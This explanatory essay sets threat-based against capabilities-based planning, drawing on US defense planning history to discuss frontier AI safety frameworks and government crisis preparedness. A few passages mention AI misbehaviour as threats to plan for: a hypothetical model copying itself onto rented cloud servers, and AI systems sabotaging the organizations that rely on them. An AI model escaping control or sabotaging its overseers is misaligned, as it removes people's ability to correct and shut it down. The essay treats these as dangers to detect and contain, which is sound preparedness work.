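# Threat-based and capabilities-based planning for frontier AI safety frameworks

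## The two approaches and how AI safety frameworks use them

Companies that build advanced AI and the government ministries that would deal with a disaster both have limited budgets for preparing. In threat-based planning, staff list the events they fear most, such as a terrorist group using a chatbot to help make a biological weapon, and then pay for the tests, filters and specialists that would stop each one or limit the damage. In capabilities-based planning, they pay for general means of response: people who quickly notice that something is wrong, the technical and legal power to shut a system off, working backups, and a duty officer who can be reached at night. Both terms come from US military planning, and emergency managers use versions of both approaches. The people who write AI safety policies now face the same choice.

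### Definitions

Threat-based planning means preparing for a small set of specified adversaries or events and judging readiness against them. In its narrowest form, the planner works from a point scenario, a single fully specified event with fixed assumptions about who acts, by what means and after how much warning. An invented point scenario for AI might involve four people with undergraduate training in biology, one stolen model and six months. Point scenarios are attractive because a planner can test against them and get a clear answer, in this case whether the safeguards stop those four people.

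The usual definition of capabilities-based planning comes from Paul Davis, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. His *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002) describes it as planning that takes uncertainty as given and seeks capabilities fit for "a wide range of modern-day challenges and circumstances", within an economic framework. Davis put uncertainty first because he considered it fundamental and thought planners tended to ignore it. By capabilities he meant general means of dealing with many possible problems. People forget the economic framework, which rules out unlimited spending on "preparing for anything that might conceivably arise". A ministry that resolves to be ready for everything must still choose what to fund before it has done capabilities-based planning in his sense. A committee of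 the US National Research Council found no official government definition and adopted Davis's. Its report, *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005), describes the goal as a portfolio of assets, including organizations and skills, that hedges risk across many possible futures.

The two approaches overlap more than their names suggest. Davis called the comparison with threat-based planning a red herring, because capabilities planners also worry about threats, and nobody would spend nearly $400 billion a year insuring against the mere possibility of something turning up somewhere. He objected to relying on one or a very few point scenarios, but he conceded that serious planning needs specific, concrete scenarios and that people think harder about a scenario that is real or close to real. The problem arises when planners treat an illustrative scenario as the forecast. In *Bad Idea* (2017), an essay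 for the Washington research institute CSIS, Kathleen Hicks called the opposition between the two approaches a largely false debate, since planners of both kinds assess threats and differ only in how wide a range they examine.

Hicks is right about the range, but the two approaches still differ in method, and that difference matters for AI. A threat-based planner starts with an event and works toward the safeguard that would stop it. A capabilities-based planner starts with a function, such as detecting, containing or restoring, and checks whether it would hold up in many different events.

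### What a safety framework and a crisis plan have to do

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A framework sets out in advance how the company will decide whether a model is safe enough to keep training or to release. Most frameworks commit the company to testing for dangerous abilities, protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from thieves who could run it without the company's safeguards, and holding back a release if its protections are inadequate.

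The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes two decisions. The developer first decides whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm if the model were released without further safeguards. If it does, the developer then decides whether the model is acceptable with the safeguards in place. This is the structure of an if-then commitment, which is a promise to take a stated measure if the model reaches a stated level of ability.

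A government's crisis plan serves a different purpose. The standard American guide for state and local planners is *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021), published by the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). It tells planners to identify tasks, allocate resources, list the legal authorities they rely on, and state unambiguously who is responsible for each major task. FEMA also wants outsiders to learn from the plan how to help and what to expect. It warns both against plans so long and detailed that responders never use them and against plans too general to direct anyone.

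For AI, a scenario in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap between the two documents. An unreleased model copies itself from the company that built it onto rented cloud computers. Someone has to detect this, and some agency has to be responsible for the problem, know whom to consult, and have the legal power to get access to the cloud provider and order a shutdown. A company's framework can make the escape less likely, but it cannot give a ministry legal powers it lacks. Mengesha and colleagues write that developers' thresholds trigger only developers' measures, and they want governments to settle their own part in the response well before any model crosses a threshold.

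### Two meanings of "capability"

The word "capability" means different things in AI frameworks and in capabilities-based planning. In an AI framework, it means what the model can do, such as write malware, explain a laboratory protocol, or run an AI experiment unaided. In capabilities-based planning, it means what the responder can do, although the Pentagon, which made the term official, had trouble agreeing on its meaning. Greater capability in a model is usually a reason for more safeguards, while greater capability in a responder is a reason for less worry. From here on, "model capability" refers to what an AI system can do, and "response capability" refers to a function that an organization can carry out when something goes wrong.

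Mengesha and colleagues define a response capability as a function applied to a target, so "contain" plus "deployment" is one capability and "contain" plus "infrastructure" is another. They distinguish capability from capacity, which is how much of the needed capability a government has. For example, a ministry can list "cut off computing power to a runaway model" as a response capability on its chart but have no capacity to do it, because no statute allows it, the ministry has no contact at the cloud company, and nobody on duty knows how.

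Most AI frameworks rest on capability thresholds, which are levels of model capability that trigger required safeguards. The double meaning of "capabilities" makes these frameworks easy to misread as capabilities-based, but they are usually threat-based because the thresholds are derived from threat models, which are stated paths from a model capability or behavior to a specific harm. According to the passages of OpenAI's framework that METR reproduces, the company maintains a threat model for each category of risk it tracks and uses it to set the thresholds. Google DeepMind's staff identify the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then define the threshold as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow one of those paths.

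The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) follows the same order. One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Another concerns AI systems that could sabotage the organizations relying on them. The company commits to analyzing the remaining risk for each threat model in its periodic risk reports, and then giving an overall assessment.

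In the view of Mengesha and colleagues, an if-then commitment partly frees a developer from prediction, because the developer need not guess when a model will cross a threshold. The developer still has to guess which thresholds to set. A harm that nobody modeled has no threshold, so no safeguard switches on when a model becomes able to cause it. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers look for such harms by studying how people use released models and by consulting experts from outside the fields already listed. The harms they find become candidates for the list of those the framework covers.

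There are good reasons to keep the list short. The Frontier Model Forum reserves frameworks for risks where the model adds real danger beyond existing tools, the harm would be very large, a credible path leads to it, and the effects could be instantaneous or irreversible. A response team can do little about a harm that is complete within hours or that nobody can undo. Such risks have to be managed mainly through prevention, which is hard to do without first naming the risk.

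Some safeguards that developers plan in response to a listed threat can also help with others. At its threshold for automated research, Anthropic plans what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would keep logs of all its critical AI-development activities in one place and use AI systems to search them for security threats and worrying behavior by human or AI insiders. Investigators could also use those logs in an incident that no threat list included.

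### A break-even example

Some arithmetic helps to show what the disagreement turns on. All the numbers that follow are invented. A ministry has one sum of money and two ways to spend it. A specific plan, built around a list of events, is 90% effective against an event on the list and 10% effective against any other. General response capacity, at the same cost, is 40% effective against everything. Let p be the chance that the next serious event is on the list. The specific plan is the better buy when

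0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) > 0.4

which simplifies to 0.8p > 0.3, so p > 0.375. The list does not have to be very good. If it has better than three chances in eight of containing the next event, the ministry should plan from it.

The 10% is carry-over, the incidental help a specific plan gives against events it wasn't designed for. Without carry-over, the condition becomes 0.9p > 0.4, so p has to exceed about 0.44. More generally, suppose the specific plan has effectiveness s against events on its list and c against other events, and general capacity has effectiveness g. If g lies between c and s, the break-even value of p is (g − c)/(s − c).

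| Specific plan, listed event | Specific plan, other event | General capacity | Specific plan wins if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 40% | 0.375 |
| 90% | 0% | 40% | 0.44 |
| 90% | 30% | 40% | 0.17 |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 70% | 10% | 40% | 0.50 |

Changing general effectiveness by ten percentage points in either direction changes the answer more than removing all carry-over does. This is awkward because a planner can rehearse a specific plan against its own scenario, but an estimate of "40% effective against everything" covers events that nobody has described.

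The example also assumes that all events are equally bad. If the listed events do three times as much harm as the others, the specific plan's 50-point advantage over general capacity when a listed event occurs is worth 150 points. The plan still loses 30 points when an unlisted event occurs, so the break-even chance that the event is on the list falls to about 0.17. This is why safety frameworks include only catastrophes. A specific plan can be worthwhile even if the event that occurs is probably not on the list, as long as the listed events are the most harmful ones.

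All of this depends on p, which nobody knows. Mengesha and colleagues point out that expert forecasts of AI progress differ by orders of magnitude, that model capabilities can emerge abruptly, and that AI systems fail in ways that are hard to foresee. Nuclear engineers can estimate risk from the historical failure rates of components, but the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that AI developers have mostly qualitative judgments, and that any numbers they have often come from asking experts. Planners call this deep uncertainty, meaning that experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on which events are possible.

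Both planners and attackers can change p. A planner can raise it by writing broader entries, such as "cyberattack" instead of "theft of model weights by a foreign intelligence service", but a plan for cyberattacks in general is unlikely to be 90% effective against each kind. An attacker can lower it, because developers publish their frameworks and someone who has read the list may choose a route that is not on it.

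With these invented numbers, a planner who doesn't know p can reasonably choose either general capacity or the specific plan, depending on the decision rule. A planner who wants the best worst case will choose general capacity, because its worst case is 40% and the specific plan's is 10%. A planner who wants to minimize the largest possible regret will choose the specific plan, because it can fall short by at most 30 points, while general capacity can fall short by 50. There is less dispute about what planners call a no-regret capability, a response capability that helps in many scenarios and does little harm in any. An agreed emergency contact at each large cloud provider is probably one, and it is cheap.

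### Mixed plans

Unlike the ministry in the example, real planners seldom have to choose one plan or the other. They have good reason to combine them, because the first money spent on either kind of preparation usually buys more than the last. FEMA distinguishes three approaches and says that planners commonly combine them. In capabilities-based planning, planners assess whether a jurisdiction has the right mix of people, training, plans and equipment to perform a required function. In function-based planning, they identify the jobs common to most emergencies and the agencies responsible for them. In scenario-based planning, they work through the effects of a particular hazard, and they use this approach mainly for the annexes to a general plan.

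The open question is which part of a plan should organize the rest. FEMA describes a base plan that sets out responsibilities and coordination for any emergency, annexes that cover common functions, and separate annexes that add what is specific to pandemics, cyber incidents or dam failures. A typical frontier safety framework starts with a list of threats and bases the tests, the safeguards and much of the monitoring on it. The choice affects which gaps people notice. Reviewers will look for missing threats if the plan is built on a list of threats, and for jobs that nobody is able to do if it is built on functions.

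## 1945 to 2001: US defense planning against named enemies

For about forty years, US defense planners prepared mainly for war with the Soviet Union. Troxell (1997), in *Force Planning in an Era of Uncertainty*, sets out the steps of threat-based planning. The planner picks a plausible war, including the events that lead up to it, works out how much force the United States would need to win, and then checks whether the country has that much. Troxell, an Army colonel and former Pentagon force planner, valued the method partly because it helped to persuade Congress and the public. Members of Congress could easily understand a question such as whether the United States could beat the Soviet Union in Germany.

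### Sizing forces against the Soviet Union

In February 1952, NATO ministers meeting in Lisbon set a goal of 90 army divisions, each of very roughly 15,000 soldiers, and 9,000 aircraft by 1954. NATO derived its force goals from an assumed level of Soviet strength, so anyone could calculate the alliance's shortfall. President Eisenhower, who wanted to cut the federal budget, accepted a shortfall in conventional forces and relied on nuclear weapons to make up for it.

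Robert McNamara, defense secretary in the 1960s, wanted enough conventional forces for "two and a half" wars: a Soviet attack on Western Europe, a Chinese attack in Southeast Asia or Korea, and a smaller emergency elsewhere. The United States never raised those forces. A chapter on force planning by AEI, a Washington research institute, calls the standard unaffordable, especially given the cost of the Vietnam War. In 1970, President Nixon announced a standard of one and a half wars. One good reason for the change was that China and the Soviet Union had fallen out by then, but Nixon also said he wanted doctrine to match what the forces could do.

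Planners treated every other danger as a "lesser-included case", assuming that a force big enough for the Soviet Union would be big enough for anything smaller. Preparations for a Soviet attack did sometimes prove useful against another enemy. In 1979 a Pentagon study of the Persian Gulf listed a variety of threats and proposed broad capabilities for the region, without settling on one enemy. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, planners turned almost entirely to a single scenario, a Soviet invasion of Iran. That invasion never came, but according to the *Report on the Bottom-Up Review* (Aspin, 1993), most of the bases and facilities that the US-led coalition used against Iraq in 1991 dated from the 1980s, when planners were preparing for it.

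### Powell's Base Force

The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989. In April 1991, General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said, "I'm running out of demons," and named Fidel Castro and Kim Il Sung as the only ones left. The Soviet Union dissolved later that year.

Powell's answer was the Base Force, a plan to cut the Cold War military by about 25 percent and keep a broad set of abilities. *Ending the Ideology of the Offense, Part I* (Johnson, 2022) quotes Powell's memoir on why airlift was still needed. Powell wrote that the military might no longer have to fly a set tonnage of equipment to Europe to meet a Soviet invasion, but it still had to move huge loads to "unpredictable trouble spots around the world".

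Powell's argument gave planners no quantity to plan from. They could work out how many aircraft they needed from the tonnage in the Soviet scenario, but they could not derive a tonnage from unpredictable trouble spots. In practice, budget considerations came first. Troxell recounts that a budget-analysis division of the Joint Staff developed the Base Force in near secrecy, with little analysis and little formal input from the armed services. The strategy staff then had to determine whether the resulting force could pursue US objectives.

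Les Aspin, then a congressman, attacked the whole approach. He argued that planners could not choose military capabilities in isolation and had to start with threats serious enough that Americans would consider going to war over them. He proposed two units of measurement. An "Iraqi equivalent" was the strength of a typical regional aggressor, and a "Desert Storm equivalent", named after the 1991 campaign against Iraq, was the most robust US building block for dealing with one. By late 1992 Powell was also describing the Base Force as a response to particular threats, and Pentagon staff were testing it against wars in Korea and the Gulf. Powell wrote in his memoir that the Base Force strategy called for forces able to fight two regional wars at nearly the same time.

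### The two standard wars

Aspin became defense secretary in 1993 and announced a large budget cut that March, before anyone had calculated its effect on the forces, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Legacy of the Bottom-Up Review* (2003). The same article reports that the Bottom-Up Review, which was meant to calculate that effect, at first called for a bigger force than the budget would cover. Aspin's team proposed "win-hold-win", in which US forces would win one war while holding off the enemy in another until reinforcements arrived. Critics attacked the idea harshly, and Aspin adopted a more demanding standard, under which the United States would be able to win two major regional conflicts "nearly simultaneously". According to Troxell, the conflicts were assumed to start about 45 days apart.

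Aspin's report, published that October, uses two main scenarios. In one, a rearmed Iraq attacks Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, and in the other, North Korea invades the South. In the report, a potential regional aggressor has 400,000 to 750,000 people under arms, 2,000 to 4,000 tanks and 500 to 1,000 combat aircraft. Each war has four phases, in which US forces help to halt the invasion, build up strength while wearing down the enemy, counterattack and win, and leave a smaller force behind to keep the peace.

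From this analysis, plus military judgment, Aspin's staff derived a "building block" of forces for one war:

- 4 to 5 Army divisions
- 4 to 5 Marine brigades
- 10 Air Force fighter wings
- 100 heavy bombers
- 4 to 5 aircraft carrier groups
- special operations forces

To plan for two wars, planners doubled most of the forces needed for one, which gave eight to ten Army divisions and 20 fighter wings. A few scarce and expensive aircraft, such as the B-2 bomber, would have to fight in the first war and then move to the second.

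Aspin gave two reasons for wanting enough forces for two wars. If the whole military were busy in Korea, another government might be tempted to attack in the Gulf. A force that could beat two regional powers would also be a hedge against one enemy, or a coalition, that turned out stronger than expected.

### Checking the claim

Because Aspin had said what the force was for, other people could check whether it was enough and argue with the Pentagon about that question. They started at once. *The Bottom-Down Review*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Representative Ike Skelton said in September 1993 that the plan flunked "simple, third-grade arithmetic". He doubted that the forces could respond quickly to even one of the wars. In early 1995 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the program was about $47 billion short over the Pentagon's multiyear budget plan. That year the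 Pentagon ran a set of exercises called Nimble Dancer and concluded that the force could win both wars.

It is hard to imagine a comparable argument over "unpredictable trouble spots". In *The U.S. Department of Defense's Planning Process*, Mazarr, Best and colleagues (2019) write that one of the main strengths of threat-based planning is that officials can explain a budget by pointing to a real adversary. They warn that when planners name no threat, each armed service can more easily describe the equipment it already owns as a needed capability.

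Most of the checking, however, took the two wars as given and covered only whether the force was big enough to fight them. GAO, the audit office of Congress, examined the Bottom-Up Review but not the reasons for choosing two conflicts. The stated need also did not determine the budget, because Aspin had already fixed the cut. The standard was mainly useful for showing the gap between promises and funding.

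### Assumptions inside the scenarios

Aspin's staff looked at how US forces would perform given the warning time, terrain, weather, length and intensity of each war, and Aspin considered the two scenarios representative of the likely ranges of these conditions. But in both scenarios, a tank-heavy army attacks an outnumbered neighbor at short notice while most US forces are elsewhere. Aspin expected allies to help in many cases, but he wanted US forces that could act alone.

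The size of the force needed for one war depended on such assumptions. Aspin wrote in the report that if the first defenders failed to stop the invasion quickly, leaders might send more forces, for example two additional Army divisions. Adding two divisions to the original four or five would increase the Army's contribution by about 40 to 50 percent.

The last phase, after victory, mattered more in the end, because US forces were occupying Iraq ten years later. For this phase, Aspin's planners listed one carrier group, one or two fighter wings, some special operations units and "a division or less of ground forces". This small force might have to occupy and administer some or all of the enemy's territory.

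RAND's *Force Planning Scenarios, 1945–2016*, a history by Eric Larson, traces how planners of conventional ground forces used scenarios. The companion study by Mazarr and colleagues, including Larson, concludes that planners had to fill gaps with judgment at every step, from choosing the scenarios to calculating the forces, so the final numbers were at least partly guesswork. Assumptions about warning time, simultaneous wars, transport and the enemy's way of fighting could massively change the forces required, and decision-makers often did not notice these assumptions. Political leaders cared less about the two-war standard than strategists did, and repeatedly modified it. Budgets heavily shaped the final force, and the United States arguably never had enough forces to meet the full set of scenarios at once.

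Mazarr and colleagues also explain why a scenario is hard to replace. A detailed scenario takes a great deal of time and money to build, and many offices have to agree on it, so people become reluctant to reopen its assumptions or pay for another. A scenario meant to illustrate a range of dangers then comes to stand for all of them. They think history suggests that scenarios are most reliable when there is one predictable threat. When several unclear threats overlap, building a scenario may only hide the uncertainty. This fits the US record, since the method suited the conditions of 1975 much better than those of 1995.

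### The wars that came

Weeks before Aspin's final report, an opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (1993) had already argued that Bosnia, Somalia, Cambodia and Nagorno-Karabakh were better examples of coming conflicts than another Gulf or Korean war. It predicted a greater need to deal with ethnic conflict, civil war, terrorism and anarchy than to repel invasions. Aspin again treated such conflicts as lesser-included cases, expecting forces for one or two Gulf Wars to be more than adequate for them. His report acknowledged that peacekeeping might need special training and equipment, but he did not expect it to have much influence on overall force structure.

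The 1990s went much as the opinion piece had predicted. US forces went to Somalia, Haiti, Rwanda, Bosnia and Kosovo. Troxell reports that operational commitments rose by 300 percent in the years after the Cold War, nearly all of them well short of a major war. Johnson describes a military designed for conventional combat that was repeatedly sent on irregular missions while its budget shrank, and that paid for them by cutting research and development. The forces did carry out these missions, so the assumption that forces designed for conventional combat could also handle other missions failed mainly because of the cost and the wear on the forces.

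It failed more seriously after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. According to RAND's *Better Defense Planning Could Use Statistics to Try to See into the Future* (2022), the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq forced the military to grow hastily, buy new equipment and develop ways of fighting it had not prepared for. Kathleen Hicks notes in her CSIS essay that the United States was the invader in Iraq, and that North Korea had still not invaded the South. The US military had instead faced large-scale counterinsurgency and scattered irregular warfare, which neither scenario included.

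### Naming threats, or naming only two

The 1991 Gulf War suggests that naming threats was not in itself a mistake. The United States fought the war with forces and methods developed against the Soviet Union, and in Johnson's judgment they performed brilliantly. Planning for the Soviet Union worked against Iraq because Iraq also fought with tanks in open country.

Powell's alternative in 1990 began without a specific enemy, but within about two years he was using two regional wars to justify the force. RAND's *Defense Planning in a Decade of Change* (2001) finds that the Base Force, the Bottom-Up Review and the 1997 review all failed to fully grasp the emerging threats or the budgets the plans would need. This is weak evidence against planning without named threats, since Powell soon stopped doing it, but it doesn't support the idea that dropping the names would have been enough to prevent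 these failures.

The problem was less the number of wars than their similarity. As AEI points out, the two wars were of similar scale, against similar enemies attacking in similar ways, and they called for a similar US response. Adding a third tank invasion to the list would have bought more of the same forces and done little for anyone trying to run a city after the enemy's government had collapsed. Giving equal weight to one long occupation or one insurgency would have tested far more. A list of AI threats could have the same defect. If five entries all begin with an untrained person asking a chatbot for help with a weapon, the list covers little more than a single entry would.

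Defenders of the two-war standard reply that this criticism misunderstands the standard's purpose. Aspin wrote that the two scenarios were "yardsticks" for assessing US forces in gross terms, not predictions. Troxell complained that people kept calling it a "two-war strategy" when the two wars only set the size of the force, and the strategy also covered peacekeeping, troops stationed abroad and deterrence of nuclear attack. The 1997 review kept the standard, though it stated that nobody could know where the next major war would occur or how the enemy would fight. In *The Measure of a Superpower*, Goure (2013) still defended two regional wars as the right measure for the United States now that the Soviet Union no longer existed.

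This is a reasonable defense of the size of the force. A town can size its fire department by asking whether it could fight two house fires at once, without predicting either one. But if the town floods, it may have the right number of firefighters and no boat. The two scenarios influenced what the Pentagon bought as well as how much. Aspin's main improvements were faster transport, stronger carrier strikes, deadlier Army firepower and smart munitions for long-range bombers, and he aimed them especially at stopping an invasion in its first days.

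The defenders also argue from deterrence, which is harder to settle because nobody can rerun the decade with a smaller force. Critics said that the United States had never fought two major wars at once, even at the height of the Cold War. Troxell answered that this was because it was ready for them. He counted 22 nearly simultaneous crises between 1946 and 1991 that required US forces, though a crisis is much smaller than a major war. His better example is 1994, when the United States was reinforcing Korea during a dispute over North Korean nuclear weapons and also sent forces to Kuwait to deter Saddam Hussein. On this view, the fact that North Korea never invaded, which Hicks pointed out, is a sign that deterrence worked.

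Aspin wrote that history suggests the United States mostly deters the wars it plans for and ends up fighting "the ones we do not anticipate". If he was right, planning against named enemies was worth the money because it deterred them, but it was a poor guide to what the troops would actually be doing. Paul Davis and other analysts who sought a wider test started from that limitation.

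## 2001 to 2006: The Pentagon adopts capabilities-based planning

The Department of Defense made capabilities-based planning official US policy with its *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* of September 30, 2001. Officials had largely finished the report before the September 11 attacks. In the foreword, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld wrote that a central objective was to shift planning from a "threat-based" model to a "capabilities-based" one. The new model would focus more on how an enemy might fight than on who the enemy might be or where a war might happen.

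### The reasoning of the 2001 review

Rumsfeld's planners thought it was easier to predict how a future enemy would fight than who it would be. According to the Department of Defense, nobody could know with confidence which country, coalition or armed group would threaten US interests "decades from now". But planners could anticipate the means an enemy might use to coerce its neighbors, keep US forces from helping an ally, or attack the United States directly. For example, they could expect a government that invaded its neighbor to aim missiles at the ports and airfields US forces needed, even if they didn't know which government it would be.

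The Department of Defense cited the varied military interventions since the Cold War as evidence that it is hard to predict who the enemy will be. But officials also noted that ballistic missiles had recently spread faster than intelligence agencies had estimated, which suggests that how an enemy will fight can be hard to predict too.

Korea and the Persian Gulf, the two standard wars of the 1990s, were also odd places to test a general-purpose force. *Transforming Defense* (Lamb, Bunn and colleagues, 2005), a National Defense University study, recounts the critics' argument that US forces would have unusual help in both. In Korea, they would fight beside more than 20 well-equipped South Korean divisions. In the Gulf, they would use a huge network of bases that the United States had built for exactly that war. Passing both tests therefore didn't show that a force could win without such help.

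Lamb and colleagues agreed with much of this but doubted the review's main premise. They argued that the locations of the two wars that followed may have been easier to predict than the tactics. The United States had considered attacking terrorist bases in Afghanistan during the 1990s, and Iraq was a well-known potential enemy. Yet many people would have expected the Taliban to switch quickly to guerrilla war instead of trying to hold the cities, and many supposed that Saddam Hussein would use chemical or biological weapons. Two wars within two years are weak evidence about a claim that concerned decades, but they show that planning around how an enemy will fight isn't safe just because it is hard to predict who the enemy will be.

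In the review, the Department of Defense told planners to stop optimizing for two regions and build a portfolio of capabilities that would work across many kinds of demand. But the size of the military would stay about the same, according to a Pentagon news story, *Quadrennial Review Shifts Transformation to High Gear* (2001).

### Davis's method

In a RAND monograph published the following April, Paul Davis tried to turn the principle into a method. He did not think the principle was new, since planners had always wanted forces that would be useful in unforeseen wars. He called the old habit of sizing forces against one or two demanding enemies "a trick, a shortcut" that had worked reasonably well only while the Soviet Union was the enemy.

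Davis's method starts with a long list of named scenarios without details. He offered 15, including a North Korean invasion of the South, Russian threats against the Baltic states, an attack on Latin American drug lords, and a US invasion to overthrow a hostile regime. The list serves only to broaden the planner's imagination.

The planner draws from it a short set of missions that matter in several scenarios and that the armed services won't prepare for unprompted. Davis thought it would be silly for a defense secretary to spend time urging the Air Force to be good at air combat. He suggested seven missions, such as halting an invading army quickly, destroying mobile missile launchers, and stopping the killing in a small conflict. Each is something a commander has to accomplish, rather than a means such as more aircraft.

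The planner then needs a measure of success for each mission and several ways to carry it out. For halting an invasion, Davis used the distance the enemy covers before it stops, with an illustrative goal of less than 100 kilometers, about the depth of Kuwait. An army that meets little resistance on the ground can advance 40 to 100 kilometers a day, so the defenders have one to two and a half days to stop it. Even a large force that arrives in the second week does not help with this mission.

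Next comes the step that most separates the method from older practice. The planner varies the assumptions of each scenario over a wide range instead of fixing them. Davis sorted the assumptions into six groups:

- the political setting, including alliances and warning time
- each side's aims and strategy
- the size and type of the forces
- how well those forces really fight, given their training and morale
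- terrain and weather
- the remaining assumptions in the model, such as how fast an army moves

The result is a map of the conditions under which each option succeeds, fails or could do either. In a study of halting an invasion in the Gulf with air and missile strikes alone, Davis and his colleagues found that the defenders met the 100-kilometer goal only when several favorable conditions held at once. In one successful case, the enemy averaged 35 kilometers a day and stopped after losing 1,000 armored vehicles. The defenders had the equivalent of at least 100 F-16 fighters on the first day, got past the enemy's air defenses within a day, and then destroyed at least four vehicles per aircraft per day. A fast enemy or a long fight against air defenses ruled out a quick halt.

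Working with such quantities also made the enemy's identity less important. The same calculation applies whether a loss of 1,000 vehicles is a fifth of a large, poorly motivated army or half of a small, determined one.

Pentagon planners had believed that their two standard war scenarios were close to worst cases, since the scenarios included larger Iraqi and North Korean armies than seemed likely to exist. Davis considered this one of the great ironies of the old system, because the scenarios demanded a lot of some US abilities and very little of others. A large army takes time to prepare, and its preparations give warning, so a scenario with a large enemy army tends to allow plenty of time to react.

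### An invented example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a country can buy one of two forces at the same price to defend an ally. The armored force travels by sea. Its first units arrive five days after the warning, and it then adds 20 points of fighting strength per day. The mixed force keeps aircraft and stored equipment worth 50 points in the region and adds 4 points per day by air. In the standard scenario, the warning comes ten days before the attack, the ally's port is working, and the defenders need 60 points in place when the attack begins.

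With ten days' warning, the armored force has 20 × (10 − 5) = 100 points and the mixed force has 50 + (4 × 10) = 90. Both win, but the armored force wins by a larger margin, so a planner who runs only the standard scenario will buy it. With four days' warning, none of the armored force has arrived, while the mixed force has 66 points and still wins.

Now suppose the enemy may also damage the port, which halves the rate at which the armored force arrives.

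| Warning | Port | Armored force | Mixed force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | working | 100 | 90 |
| 10 days | damaged | 50 | 90 |
| 4 days | working | 0 | 66 |
| 4 days | damaged | 0 | 66 |

The mixed force wins in all four cases against the standard enemy, and the armored force wins in one. Against a larger enemy that takes 95 points to stop, the armored force still wins in that one case and the mixed force never does. The armored force therefore needs at least eight days' warning even with a working port, and the mixed force needs the enemy to be of ordinary size. The planner can also use the table to identify purchases that were not on the original list, such as missile defenses for the port.

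The mixed force wins four of the eight cases and the armored force wins two, but this does not settle which force to buy, because the cases are not equally likely or important. If the one war the country must win is against the larger enemy, the armored force may be the better choice. Lamb and colleagues criticized enthusiasts who wanted the Pentagon to run hundreds of cases and buy whichever force worked in the most of them, because the country could end up badly prepared for the few wars that mattered most.

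The same kind of test would suit AI safeguards. A company that has checked its defenses against four novices with six months could vary the number of people, their training and the time they have to look for the point where the defenses fail.

### What the wider test costs

Eight cases fit on a sheet of paper, but twelve assumptions with three possible values each give 3¹², or 531,441, cases. If a detailed simulation took an hour per case, one computer would need about 60 years for each option.

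Davis therefore wanted planners to begin with simple models that have about a dozen variables. A good analyst with a personal computer could use such a model to learn within hours which combinations led to success or failure. But Davis called simple models "at best simple and at worst simplistic", so he also wanted planners to check them against detailed simulations, war games and field data. The National Research Council committee came to a similar view in 2005. It doubted that large, complex models could ever cover the range of cases, and it recommended simple models for most of the work and in-depth analysis in a few places.

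The committee also saw practical obstacles. Analysts had to reduce thousands of results to a few choices that a senior official could understand, but the committee found that offices always working to a deadline rarely did this. Planners often took their baseline assumptions from a weapon's specifications instead of its likely performance. There were few, if any, proven tools for analyzing insurgents and terrorists, and analysts could vary the number of tanks much more easily than the loyalty of a city's population.

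The analysis explores only the missions and variables that somebody has put in, which limits how much it could have helped the Pentagon in Iraq. Davis had listed an invasion to change a regime among his 15 scenarios a year before the United States carried one out. But his seven priority missions, which he offered only as an illustration, did not include governing the country afterward. Without that mission, a planner could have varied every assumption about the invasion and still not have learned what the occupation would require.

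### Choosing within a budget

Once planners know where each option works, they have to decide what to buy. Davis saw no rigorous way to do this. A defense secretary has to compare a faster response to invasions with better pay, spare parts, research and the confidence of allies, and no formula can weigh these without someone's judgment.

He proposed a scorecard to organize the judgment. Each candidate gets a score from 0 to 10 under several weighted headings, such as performance in two classes of conflict and effect on deterrence. The existing force scores 5. In his made-up illustration, a package of small precision bombs raises the weighted score from 5.0 to 6.2 for $50 million. A large package of communications and surveillance systems raises it to 7.0 but costs $2 billion. The bombs go to the top of the list and the large package goes to the bottom, although it does more good in total.

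The ranking depends on the weights, which is a weakness. Davis suggested repeating the exercise with about three sets of priorities, each of which a sensible official might hold. One official might care most about readiness for the next crisis and another about powerful enemies 20 years ahead. If an item ranks high every time, even people who prefer something else will find it embarrassing not to fund it. He expected the small bombs and a permanent joint headquarters to pass this test. Such items often went unfunded because they were dull or belonged to no single service.

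Davis also knew that formal comparison could do harm. He recalled the decision around 1980 to create a rapid deployment force for the Persian Gulf, where the United States had almost no military capability. Opponents could have run a model in which shifting only two or three of NATO's roughly 40 divisions away from Europe caused NATO to lose a war there. Successive defense secretaries saw a large benefit at modest cost and went ahead without a detailed comparison.

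Davis used the scorecard to enforce the economic part of his definition. If every useful capability counted as a requirement, planners would be buying the general insurance he had ruled out. In his scheme, leaders decide on requirements after seeing the options and costs, rather than planners deducing them from an intelligence forecast. The Pentagon had apparently reasoned this way about parachute troops. It could drop a brigade but did not pay for the ability to drop a division, because a larger force was expensive and planners had trouble thinking of when they would use it.

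Davis did not think planners could decide how much military force was enough by multiplying the probability of each war by the harm it would do, because the forces they might cut may be what deters the war.

### Why threats stayed in the analysis

Davis objected to fixed scenarios, not to planning around threats, and the speeds and army sizes in his analysis all describe someone's forces. The National Research Council committee agreed that relying on fixed scenarios was more of a problem in earlier planning than planning around threats.

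Rumsfeld's slogan of moving from "threat-based" to "capabilities-based" planning was easy to read as a choice between the two. Lamb and colleagues report that this apparent choice slowed the Pentagon's work on its planning scenarios. If threats no longer mattered, there seemed little reason to spend time describing them.

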